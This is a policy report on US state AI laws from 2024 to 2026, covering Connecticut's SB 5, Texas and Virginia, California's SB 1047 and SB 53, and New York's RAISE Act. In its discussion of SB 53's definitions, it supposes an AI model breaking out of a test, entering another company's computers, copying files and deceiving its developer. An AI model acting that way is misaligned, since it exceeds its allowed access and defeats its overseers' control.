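The 2026 bill, SB 5, was titled *An Act Concerning Online Safety*. It dealt mainly with companion chatbots, workers and whistleblowers, and regulated automated decisions only in employment. Maroney moved AI regulation out of the dispute over business costs and closer to child protection, where Lamont also wanted a law. Idaho's sponsor had used a similar tactic in 2019, when he moved his risk-score bill out of the dispute over criminal justice.

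Maroney had more help this time. In the first days of the session he held a joint press conference with Attorney General William Tong, who backed many of the bill's ideas. He then added parts of two bills that Lamont had requested, on a regulatory sandbox and on children's use of social media and chatbots. He also dropped a duty on employers to give a "high-level statement" of the reasons for an adverse decision, which he told Pluribus News the governor's office had asked him to remove (*Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*).

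The table tracks the main duties through the 2025 and 2026 texts. The 2025 changes are from MultiState's *Connecticut's AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025).

| | SB 2 as introduced, 2025 | SB 2 as the Senate passed it, 2025 | SB 5 as enacted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | Removed | None; using AI is no defense to a discrimination claim |
| Impact assessments | Yes | Removed | None |
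| Notice that AI is influencing a decision | Yes | Yes, for all consequential decisions | Employment only |
| Explanation and human review after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes | None |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Yes | Removed | Yes, for systems with over a million monthly users |
| Regulatory sandbox | Yes | Yes | A plan for one |

The Senate passed SB 5 on April 21, 2026, by 32 to 4, the same tally as in 2025. The House, which had never voted on either version of SB 2, passed the bill 131 to 17 on May 1, and Lamont signed it on May 27. Narrowing the bill cannot fully explain its passage, because Maroney had already cut the most contested duties in 2025 and still failed. CT Mirror interpreted the merger as a sign that Lamont was now willing to tie his own proposals to Maroney's, which gave the governor something to lose from a veto.

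Events outside Connecticut probably helped too. *SB 5 in Five*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists eight other states with laws on companion chatbots. O'Keefe's argument against going first was much weaker by then.

### Three complete rewrites in a week

The General Law Committee, which Maroney co-chairs, voted in February to have the bill drafted and held a hearing on March 4. The nonpartisan drafting office and the legislature's research and fiscal analysts then worked on the committee's version until April 2, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2026).

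Maroney then offered three amendments of 61, 69 and 71 pages, each replacing the entire bill. The Senate adopted the last one on the day it voted. "I just got this bill," said Senator Rob Sampson, a Republican, who thought it was the third or fourth replacement in about 24 hours, CT Mirror reported. The dates on the fiscal analyses partly support him. Analysts dated their note on the first amendment April 14, a week before the vote, and those on the other two April 21, so members received two full versions within about a day. Sampson may also have been counting unofficial drafts.

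The speed affected the staff as well as the senators. Twelve analysts' initials appear on the Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026) for the second amendment. The office's note for the third has only three and names no reviewer. It describes section 33 twice, once mistakenly as a competition costing at least $50,000, which is in section 32. A corrected note came out the next day, after the Senate had voted. The mistake was harmless, but it shows how little time the staff had to check the note.

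Several things limited the damage. Senator Paul Cicarella, the committee's senior Republican, spent much of the first hour of debate asking Maroney to explain the bill. Cicarella had spoken against SB 2 in 2025 and had reviewed its late changes with Maroney and a Republican staff lawyer, but he supported SB 5 in 2026. The House then had the Senate's text for ten days and passed it unchanged. Maroney said he combined so many bills because the session was nearly over.

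The rewrites also made the chatbot rules easier to comply with. The committee's version would have kept minors from using a chatbot if it was reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot was capable of encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating. Determined users can get most general chatbots to do something like this, so the rule might have amounted to a ban for minors. The final act instead requires preventive measures that meet or exceed industry standards. It also dropped a penalty of up to $15,000 a day and reduced how often chatbots must remind adults that they aren't talking to a human, from every hour to every three hours.

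Other changes weakened the bill without making it clearer. The committee's version required the largest AI developers to investigate employees' reports of catastrophic risk, eliminate any danger they confirmed, and send monthly updates to the employee who reported it. The final act requires only "reasonable updates". Legislators also dropped a health program that would have cost $2 million a year. The bill's estimated first-year cost fell from at least $4.3 million to between $1.7 million and $2 million.

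### What took effect in October 2026

The act starts in stages, which the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) and FPF's guide set out.

| Start | Main duties |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2026 | Clear terms for AI subscriptions; no retaliation against whistleblowers at developers of the most capable models; origin data in AI-generated images, audio and video; disclosure to the Labor Department when mass layoffs are related to AI; no use of automated hiring tools as a defense to discrimination claims |
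| January 1, 2027 | Companion chatbot rules; anonymous reporting channels at the largest developers |
| October 1, 2027 | Notices to job applicants and employees |
| January 1, 2028 | Social media rules for minors; recommendations for a sandbox |

The state's own guidance is unclear about these dates. In September 2026 the Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026) described the rights consumers would have from October 1. For this act, it lists the chatbot rules, the employer's written notice and the ban on discrimination. But the chatbot rules start three months after October 1, and the employer's notice a year after. It also omits the subscription, origin-data and whistleblower rules that did start in October. If the office that enforces the law has trouble summarizing it, small employers will probably have more trouble with it.

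### Virginia's veto

Maldonado's bill, HB 2094, would have regulated companies that develop, deploy or use high-risk AI systems, much as Colorado's 2024 act did. The legislature passed it narrowly in early 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI is being implemented in government. How does that work legislatively?*, the main concern was that the bill would burden the state's economy, particularly small businesses without the resources to comply. Youngkin was not wary of AI itself, and that summer he ordered a pilot program in which AI agents would search Virginia's regulations for contradictions and redundancies.

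Virginia's 2021 privacy law had shown that the legislature could pass a long technical bill in a short session, but in 2025 the governor's position mattered more. Youngkin, a Republican, had objections close to those of Lamont, a Democrat. Jared Polis of Colorado, also a Democrat, had similar reservations but signed his state's bill.

Maroney dealt with Governor Lamont in three successive sessions and had time to learn what he would accept. Virginia doesn't allow governors to serve consecutive terms, so anything Maldonado learned about Youngkin's preferences would have stopped being useful when his term ended in January 2026.

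### Texas and the two-year calendar

Capriglione's first draft for Texas was a broad bill on high-risk AI, but the act that passed in 2025, HB 149, is much narrower. It prohibits "social scoring" systems that give or deny people certain benefits, limits the use of AI to capture biometric data, and requires state agencies to disclose how they use AI. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

Capriglione was still accepting changes to basic terms late in the session. In May, a Senate committee changed the definition of artificial intelligence, exempted some biometric data used to develop AI, and clarified the disclosure rules for health care. It also treated banks that follow banking law as complying with the act's rules against discrimination, MultiState reported.

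A failed bill delays a sponsor longer in Texas, where the legislature meets in regular session every two years. Maroney failed to pass a bill in Connecticut in 2024 and 2025 and succeeded in 2026. A Texas sponsor who began in 2025 and had the same results would not pass a law until 2029. That wait gives a sponsor good reason to accept a narrow act, but a Republican legislature wary of regulation would probably have pushed Capriglione in the same direction under any calendar. Texas's experience therefore can't show how much the two-year cycle mattered by itself. Annual sessions in Virginia and Connecticut did not produce broad laws on high-risk AI either.

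### What the sponsors contributed

Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in Connecticut throughout Maroney's three attempts, so party control can't explain why SB 5 passed and SB 2 didn't. The speaker, the governor and the two Senate leaders who backed Maroney also stayed the same. Connecticut has no term limits, which made this continuity more likely. In a state where leaders change every two years, Maroney might have had to persuade a new speaker before each attempt.

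Industry opposition continued in 2026. CCIA (2026) opposed the bill at its committee hearing, and NetChoice, another technology trade group, urged legislators to wait for a federal law. But several House Republicans said the new version had addressed many of their concerns about small businesses, so Maroney had separated local employers' complaints from those of the national trade groups.

Maroney probably mattered most for the whistleblower and origin-data rules, and for getting the whole act into one bill that Governor Lamont would sign. Lamont wanted the sandbox and the social media rules, so another legislator could have carried those. Some of the employment section came from a labor committee bill. Maroney's position as committee co-chair helped, and a successor might inherit it, but his knowledge of two failed negotiations would be harder to pass on.

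Maldonado got a demanding bill through a closely divided legislature, which is evidence of skill, but it did not become law. Capriglione had the easiest political conditions, with Republicans in control of the legislature and the governor's office. His main contribution may have been cutting his draft until it could pass before the session ended.

### How the Connecticut and Texas laws do on the five checks

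Connecticut's act defines companion chatbots narrowly but applies its subscription rules much more broadly. A companion chatbot must give adaptive, human-like responses and be able to sustain a relationship across several interactions, and the act lists seven exclusions, including customer service tools and narrow educational software. The subscription rules cover any product that "uses or incorporates" AI, which the act defines as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as recommendations. A paid music service that suggests songs would apparently qualify, so it would have to disclose any limits on the service and obtain the customer's written acceptance before charging a fee.

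CCIA said after the rewrites that the bill was still too broad and would affect customer service chats and productivity software. The chatbot section excludes both unless a company markets them as companions. But the complaint is partly valid for the subscription section, which would cover a word processor with an AI feature if a consumer paid for it monthly.

Most of Connecticut's duties are notices, which companies can provide cheaply. The chatbot rules are harder to comply with. FPF points out that the act requires "evidence-based methods" for detecting suicidal users and forbids fostering "inappropriate emotional dependence" in minors without defining either phrase. The committee's version let the consumer protection commissioner write rules for the subscription and whistleblower sections, but the rewrites removed that power. Texas's act requires less of companies, since its ban on social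 scoring creates no paperwork for businesses that don't do it.

Connecticut estimated enforcement costs better than Colorado did. Its Office of Fiscal Analysis expected the attorney general to need seven more employees, including three lawyers and two technology analysts, at $483,556 in the first year and $628,075 in the second, plus benefits. Colorado's analysts had allowed $46,190 for one year. But the Connecticut estimate did not itself provide funding, and other parts of the act require agencies to do new work within their existing budgets, including the Office of Higher Education, which must organize AI programs although the analysts expected it to need a $150,000 contractor every year.

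The enforcement provisions also have weaknesses. A developer that punishes a whistleblower faces a penalty of at most $1,000 per violation, though a court can also order it to stop and to pay the state's legal costs. Most sections say that only the attorney general can enforce them and expressly rule out private lawsuits. The section on chatbots and minors also gives enforcement only to the attorney general, but it doesn't expressly rule out private lawsuits. A court would probably still reject a parent's lawsuit, but another day of careful review might have made the sections match. Texas also relies on its attorney general for enforcement.

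Neither law has needed an emergency rewrite, but this is weak evidence. Connecticut's most demanding rules have not yet taken effect, and Texas's legislature has had little opportunity to amend its act because it has had no regular session since passing it and won't have one until January 2027.

Connecticut may need to correct its employment section before then. The notice duty applies to an employer that "deploys" a system on or after October 1, 2027, and the act defines "deploy" as putting a system into use. An employer that installed its software in September 2027 could argue that it never has to notify anyone, though the more natural reading is that each new use counts. The attorney general can also offer employers 60 days to correct a violation, but only for violations through the end of 2027, three months after the duty begins. That short window may be left over from an earlier start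 date.

The social media section of SB 5, which came from the governor's proposals, is the part most at risk in court. It limits minors by default to one hour a day of personalized recommendations, and FPF notes that a court recently blocked a comparable limit in Virginia. It also requires health warnings, and a court has blocked Colorado's warning law. NetChoice sued Minnesota over a similar requirement the week the Connecticut House voted. The federal task force set up to challenge state AI laws is also a threat, although Maroney doubted that SB 5 made Connecticut more of a target than it already was as a Democratic state. The chatbot and hiring rules are in separate sections, so they would probably survive if a court struck down the social media rules.

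## Frontier AI laws in California and New York, 2024 to 2026

California and New York have far more legislative staff than Connecticut, where analysts had to describe two complete versions of Maroney's bill on the same day. Their legislatures rank first and third on the Squire index. If staff can substitute for a determined legislator, champions should matter less in these two states than almost anywhere else. In 2025 both states passed frontier AI laws, which apply to developers of the most capable general models and address severe harms those models might cause, such as mass casualties.

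### What a California bill analysis contains

In California, the staff of each policy committee publish an analysis of a bill before its hearing. For example, John Bennett, on the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, prepared the 29-page *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) for a hearing on September 11, 2025. He summarized each provision in plain language and set out the existing law. He then explained how frontier models work and what experts fear from them, described the history of an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed, and compared SB 53 with a New York bill on the same subject. The analysis also includes long extracts from a supporter's letter and an opponents' letter, and a list of every group that took a position.

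The analysis was most useful for tracking changes. Legislators had rewritten SB 53 on the Assembly floor six days earlier, and Bennett listed 13 ways the new text was narrower than the version the committee had approved in July. An Assembly rule sends a bill back to committee after such a rewrite, so members got a new analysis and a hearing. The hearing was short, and the chair allowed two witnesses on each side and two minutes for each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

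Specialists make mistakes too. Bennett described the vetoed bill's computing threshold in operations "per second", which measures a computer's speed. The threshold was actually the total number of calculations used to train a model. He stated SB 53's threshold correctly, so the error did no harm.

The Senate also probably kept the same analyst on AI bills for two years, even after it gave the subject its own committee. The initials CK appear on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), on that committee's 2025 analysis of a bill on automated decisions, and on the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1248 (Cabaldon)* (2026).

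New York publishes much less of this work. Each bill comes with a memorandum from its sponsor, and much of the policy staff works for the majority party's leadership in each chamber. That makes it hard for outsiders to tell what the staff contributed to a particular law.

### SB 1047 and the governor's experts

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, carried SB 1047 in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to put safeguards in place before training, including the ability to fully shut down the model. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1.

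Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that a law covering only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. Although the bill came from the best-staffed legislature in the country, he sought that evidence from outside experts, commissioning a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley.

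Wiener started again in 2025 with a much smaller bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It drew no timely opposition at the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. The working group's final report, published on June 17, stressed independent evaluation and recommended, among other things, that developers disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents. By July 8 Wiener had amended SB 53 to include many of these ideas, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. He could do this in three weeks because he already had a bill halfway through the legislature, much as Simitian had with his breach-notice clause in 2002.

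The September rewrite cut a good deal from the bill. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. The Assembly passed the new text 59 to 7 on September 12, the Senate accepted it 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 calculations; most duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
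| Safety measures | Safeguards and a shutdown capability before training; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Developer writes, publishes and follows its own safety framework |
| Disclosure | Redacted records open to the public | A public report on each new model |
| Outside audits | Required | None |
| Cloud computing firms | Must check whether customers plan to train a covered model | No duties |
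| Rule-making | A new Board of Frontier Models | None on scope; the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, 30 percent for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have penalized developers whose models caused death, injury or theft, or endangered the public, while SB 53 penalizes large developers that fail to publish a required document, report an incident or follow their own framework. For a model that cost $500 million in computation, the maximum penalty for a first offense would have been $50 million under SB 1047, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

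SB 53 mainly differed from SB 1047 in demanding much less of developers. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models does not explain why he signed SB 53, which has the same focus. SB 53 moved even further from the advice of his expert working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size and cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer with influential models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted that warning in their letter on SB 53.

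### New York's RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, got the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act through New York's legislature in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. (Bores and Wiener both ran for Congress in 2026.) The RAISE Act set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. SB 1047's formula would have set the same maximums for a model that cost $100 million to train, which was also the RAISE Act's cost threshold, so the New York sponsors may have started from Wiener's vetoed bill.

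Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December 19 to sign New York's AI safety and transparency bill. By then California had a frontier AI law, and the industry was pressing her to weaken the bill while its sponsors wanted stronger safeguards, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul wrote in her approval memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed on the condition that legislators would amend the act, and the memorandum recorded some of the agreed changes.

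They introduced the amending bill on January 6, 2026, the day before the new session opened, and Hochul signed it on March 27. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how much of the original text was replaced with California's, although several of the legislature's provisions remained.

| | RAISE Act as passed, 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended, 2026 |
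|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $100 million in computing costs for a model above 10^26 calculations | Models above 10^26 calculations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds as California |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
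| How the rules can change | No built-in process | Department of Technology advises the legislature | A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules |

One detail of the bargain suggests that the industry's arguments carried over from California to New York. In September 2025 the trade groups complained that SB 53 did not account for outsiders who modify a developer's model. Hochul's memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), addressed the same problem by letting developers explain what they do not know when they report an incident with such a model.

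Researchers have found that less professional legislatures copy more bills from other states. New York has one of the most professional state legislatures, but it replaced its own text with California's. It had the staff to improve the original bill, so a shortage of drafters was probably not the reason. The governor wanted the two laws to match, which also makes compliance cheaper for the few companies that both laws cover.

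### Outside sponsors and what staff added

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its "author", and a "sponsor" is an outside group that proposes the bill or helps to write and promote it. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53: Encode, which young activists founded to campaign on AI; the Secure AI Project; and Economic Security California Action. Encode and Economic Security California Action had also sponsored SB 1047, together with the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Wiener therefore kept two of his sponsors for SB 53, along with what they had learned from the veto of SB 1047.

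Anthropic, a frontier model developer, endorsed SB 53 and wrote that the bill would formalize what it and many of its competitors already did. The list of supporters has more than fifty other names, including three slightly different versions of Encode's. New York has no formal equivalent of California's bill sponsors, so the public record shows less about who helped Bores and Gounardes draft their bill.

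The committee staff's effect on SB 53 is easiest to see in July 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published proposed amendments with its analysis for the July 16 hearing. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) refers to a version of the bill dated July 17. California committees usually settle such amendments with the bill author's office beforehand, so the staff probably helped write them.

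But the biggest changes came in September, when the bill lost its independent audits and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Bennett listed those changes as concessions to the bill's opponents. He noted that the working group had emphasized independent evaluation and that the new text left outside auditors without whistleblower protection. Members could read this before they voted, and they passed the bill anyway. As with driverless cars in 2012, staff identified the weaknesses and politicians decided what to do about them.

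### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act do on the five checks

SB 53's definitions are precise, but some are too narrow. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a model broke out of a test, entered another company's computers and copied files without hurting anyone, its developer would probably not have to report it unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The law defines that risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Narrow definitions spare the state trivial reports, but officials may not hear of the most informative near misses.

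Developers can carry out the duties easily. They can meet the reporting requirement with the "system cards" that many already publish with new models, and they may black out trade secrets if they explain why. But each large developer writes the framework it has to follow, so a developer that promises little has few commitments it could break. Anthropic responds that without a law, competition would tempt companies to cut back the safety work they now do voluntarily.

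California sends AI incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with fires and earthquakes, and relies on the attorney general to seek penalties. New York's new office can write and enforce rules, and it belongs to a department that already supervises banks and insurers (Pozza, Scott and White 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Its power to write rules should help New York when a threshold such as 10^26 calculations goes out of date, whereas California's legislature would have to pass a new bill.

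SB 53 took effect in January 2026 without an emergency rewrite. The RAISE Act was rewritten before it took effect, but this is weaker evidence of bad drafting than Colorado's experience, because Hochul and the legislature agreed on the changes when she signed, and the amendment became law 14 weeks later. Polis had signed Colorado's act with only a general request for improvement, and two years of argument followed. Hochul's complaint about vague obligations suggests some drafting faults, although she also had reason to present a concession to industry as a technical correction.

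It is too early to judge the laws' results. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and California's first official reports on incidents and whistleblowers are due the same day. Those reports will combine and anonymize the cases, so they may show how many incidents occurred but not which companies were responsible.

California has returned to the subject of AI audits after dropping compulsory ones from SB 53. In 2026 the legislature passed SB 813, which tells a state agency to set requirements for independent organizations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). Tobey and colleagues reported that Newsom had signed legislation on independent audits by mid-September. As Wiley describes them, neither bill makes audits compulsory,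 but both prepare for that step by establishing who is qualified to do them.

### Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bills on automated decisions

Few state legislators working on AI have had as much staff support as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from Orinda, or have worked on one subject for as long. She chaired the Assembly privacy committee, whose staff wrote the analyses of SB 53. Her bill AB 1018 would have regulated automated systems that help decide who gets a job, an apartment, a loan or medical care, much as Colorado's 2024 act did. Two outside groups, the California branch of the Service Employees International Union and TechEquity Action, sponsored the bill, which never became law.

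In 2025, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan tried for the third year to pass a bill on automated decisions. The Assembly passed the bill, AB 1018, by 50 to 16, and two Senate committees approved it, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). On September 12 she announced that she was pausing it until the next year to continue talks with the governor's office and more than 70 opponents, CalMatters (2025) reported. The same day, she presented Wiener's SB 53 on the Assembly floor, and it passed.

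She returned in August 2026 with a much smaller bill. The original would have required developers to evaluate their systems' performance, and companies using the systems to undergo third-party audits and let people opt out. By the end of August, developers only had to supply instructions and technical information. Companies using the systems still had to tell people beforehand, but a general notice on a website was enough. After an unfavorable decision, they had 30 days to explain the system's role, and they had to offer an appeal. These requirements were close to those Colorado had enacted in May. In *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), OCBC, an Orange County business group, acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill because it added another layer of rules and the threat of lawsuits.

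The Senate amended AB 1018 again on August 28. Under the 72-hour rule, it could vote no earlier than August 31, the last day of the session, and the Assembly would then have had to accept the changes the same day. The Senate did not vote, and the bill is missing from the last day's actions in the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026). Because this was the second year of a two-year session, a sponsor will have to start again with a new bill. That day the Senate passed another of Bauer-Kahan's bills, on 3D-printed guns, by 29 to 10, so she could still get legislation through.

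The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) reproduces, shows that good staff can draft well and still run out of time. Its definition of an automated decision system simply excludes spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters, whereas Colorado's 2024 list of exclusions had excluded nothing. But an exemption for financial companies pointed to a paragraph that did not exist, and a clause about discrimination cited the wrong definitions. Both errors probably date from a late renumbering, and a court would have had little trouble with them. Connecticut's much smaller staff made the same kind of mistake in a hurry.

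Wiener and Bauer-Kahan worked in the same legislature, with the same governor and similar access to specialist staff. The main difference was who would have to comply. SB 53 places its main duties on a few very large companies, one of which supported it, and the September analysis lists only nine groups as opposed or seeking amendments. AB 1018 would have applied to employers, landlords, lenders, insurers and hospitals across the state, and most of them could turn to a trade association to oppose it.

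Some regulation of automated decisions, Bauer-Kahan's subject, has become law by other routes. The state's privacy agency adopted rules on them in 2025. In 2026 Newsom signed Senator Jerry McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act (Alajaji, 2026, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*). The act limits the use of automated decision systems to discipline or dismiss workers, a small part of what AB 1018 covered.

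Wiener's personal contribution was larger than the final vote on SB 53 suggests. Several legislators could have turned the recommendations in Newsom's expert report into a bill, and Bauer-Kahan was well placed to do so. But Newsom commissioned the report only after Wiener had gotten SB 1047 to his desk. In New York, Hochul could have asked any legislator to introduce a copy of California's law. But without Bores and Gounardes's bill, she would have faced no deadline for deciding whether the state should have a frontier AI law. Ample legislative staff made these champions easier to replace as drafters, but staff could not have forced either governor to take up the subject.

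## What happens when sponsors leave or come under pressure, 2025 and 2026

Alex Bores's last term in the New York Assembly ends on December 31, 2026, the day before his RAISE Act takes effect. Scott Wiener is leaving the California Senate for Congress after SB 53's first year in force. If state AI laws depend on their sponsors, departures like these should do damage. Other members may not take up the issue, or they may amend away a compromise that no remaining member remembers. Pressure on a sponsor who stays can also stop a bill, and in 2026 it came from campaign money and the White House.

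### Twelve sponsors and where they are now

A fair count of departures requires choosing the list of legislators before checking who left. The twelve below all worked on prominent AI or privacy bills, some of which failed. Kirk Cullimore and Jefferson Moss sponsored Utah's 2024 law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with AI. Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland senator, belongs to the multistate working group that Maroney founded. Where the table gives a date, it is when the sponsor was last reported in office, so a few of those sponsors may have left since.

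| Sponsor | State | Position | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Rodriguez | Colorado | Finishing his last Senate term | Term limit |
| Giovanni Capriglione | Texas | Did not run again in 2026 | Retirement |
| Scott Wiener | California | Won a seat in Congress | Higher office |
| Alex Bores | New York | Finishing his last Assembly term | Ran for Congress and lost |
| Jefferson Moss | Utah | Left the House in 2025 | State government job |
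| James Maroney | Connecticut | In office; ran again in November 2026 | |
| Monique Priestley | Vermont | In office, August 2026 | |
| Andrew Gounardes | New York | In office, early 2026 | |
| Kirk Cullimore | Utah | Senate majority leader, February 2026 | |
| Michelle Maldonado | Virginia | In office, May 2025 | |
| Katie Fry Hester | Maryland | In office, May 2025 | |
| Daniel Zolnikov | Montana | In office, 2025 session | |

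Term limits forced out only Rodriguez. He took office in January 2019, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Term Limit Information for Members of the Colorado State Senate* (2026) lists 2026 as the end of his eligibility. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Capriglione said in June 2025 that he would run for an eighth term, then changed his mind in July. Wiener won the election to succeed Nancy Pelosi, beating Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Moss, the Utah House majority leader, resigned to lead the governor's economic development office. The Connecticut State Elections Enforcement Commission's *Itemized Campaign Finance Disclosure Statement* shows that Maroney was raising money for another term in the same seat.

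None of the five sponsors who left had lost an election for the seat they held. This is typical, since far more state legislators choose to leave than lose reelection.

Five of the twelve sponsors left (42 percent), about twice the one-fifth of legislators who leave at an ordinary election. At the ordinary rate, five or more of twelve would still leave about 7 percent of the time. If Moss is excluded because his move within state government doesn't count as leaving, four of eleven left, and four or more would leave by chance about 16 percent of the time. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 72 percent.

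The list isn't a random sample either. Legislators become known for large bills, and that reputation helps them run for Congress, so sponsors on any such list may leave more often than their colleagues for reasons unrelated to AI. Rodriguez's exit was ordinary in Colorado, where six senators and 15 House members, 21 of the 100 legislators, were not seeking to return to their seats, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado legislature braces for high turnover* (2026).

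### What followed the departures

Besides Rodriguez, Colorado is losing both House sponsors of its 2024 AI Act. Brianna Titone has reached her term limit, and Manny Rutinel gave up his seat to run for Congress. All three will leave the legislature within weeks of the replacement law's start on January 1, 2027. Governor Polis and Attorney General Weiser are also finishing their second terms, the most the state allows in a row. Representative Emily Sirota ran for Rodriguez's seat, but his successor will not inherit his post as majority leader or his knowledge of two years of negotiations. For that knowledge, the state will have to rely mostly on the attorney general's office, whose lawyers drafted the rules.

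Texas legislators have not yet had a chance to amend or neglect HB 149, because the first regular session without Capriglione opens in January 2027. Armin Mizani, the mayor of Keller, announced for the seat the day after Capriglione withdrew, and his endorsers included some of the House's most right-wing members. Government Technology's *State Rep. Giovanni Capriglione Cancels Re-election Bid* describes Capriglione as the state's most prominent legislator on technology in recent sessions and counts five technology bills that he wrote or co-wrote and the governor signed in 2025. One of them set up the Texas Cyber Command, which will keep its staff whoever holds his seat. But the command works on cybersecurity, so it won't preserve much of what he learned while narrowing the AI bill.

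The frontier AI laws look safer. California passed its No Robo Bosses Act and two bills on AI auditing while Wiener was campaigning, and the committee analysts who know the subject work for the legislature rather than for him. In New York, Gounardes carried the RAISE Act in the Senate, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules without a sponsor. Other members have also taken up AI. Senator Michelle Hinchey's bill would require companies with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded companies, to report how AI affects their hiring. It passed in June 2026 and was waiting for Hochul's signature in August (Mukherjee 2026, *Keeping Pace with AI*).

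The largest changes to the Colorado and New York laws came while their sponsors were still in office. Rodriguez carried the bill that repealed his own act, and New York replaced much of the RAISE Act while Bores and Gounardes were both serving. A sponsor's presence evidently doesn't protect a law from a governor who wants it changed. The 2027 sessions will begin to show whether a sponsor's absence does further harm. In the clearest older case, Reuven Carlyle's retirement in Washington made little difference to the deadlock over a general privacy law.

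### The money spent for and against Alex Bores

Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light regulation of AI, made him its main target. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that the group spent roughly $8 million against him and that its donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Newsday (2026) said the group opposed him because of his AI legislation.

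Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the choice of the retiring incumbent, Jerry Nadler. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher led 39 percent to 35, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). "They wanted to make me an example," Bores said of the donors in his concession speech.

Bores's loss is weak evidence that the attacks on him worked, because more AI money supported him than opposed him. Public First Action, a super PAC with links to Anthropic, spent around $11 million supporting him, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. He also faced a crowded field that included Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the attacks made Bores nationally known, and says later candidates are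 unlikely to hide their support for AI safety.

The wider record doesn't show that the money decides races either. Fortune (2026) looked at 35 elections and reported that AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million on 2026 races by late June, about $22 million of it from groups that want lighter regulation and nearly $28 million from groups that want more safety rules. The magazine concluded that both sides were getting very little for it. Wiener, whose bills had angered much of the same industry, won his race in November. *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) reports at least $18 million in spending behind him, compared with $5 million for Chan.

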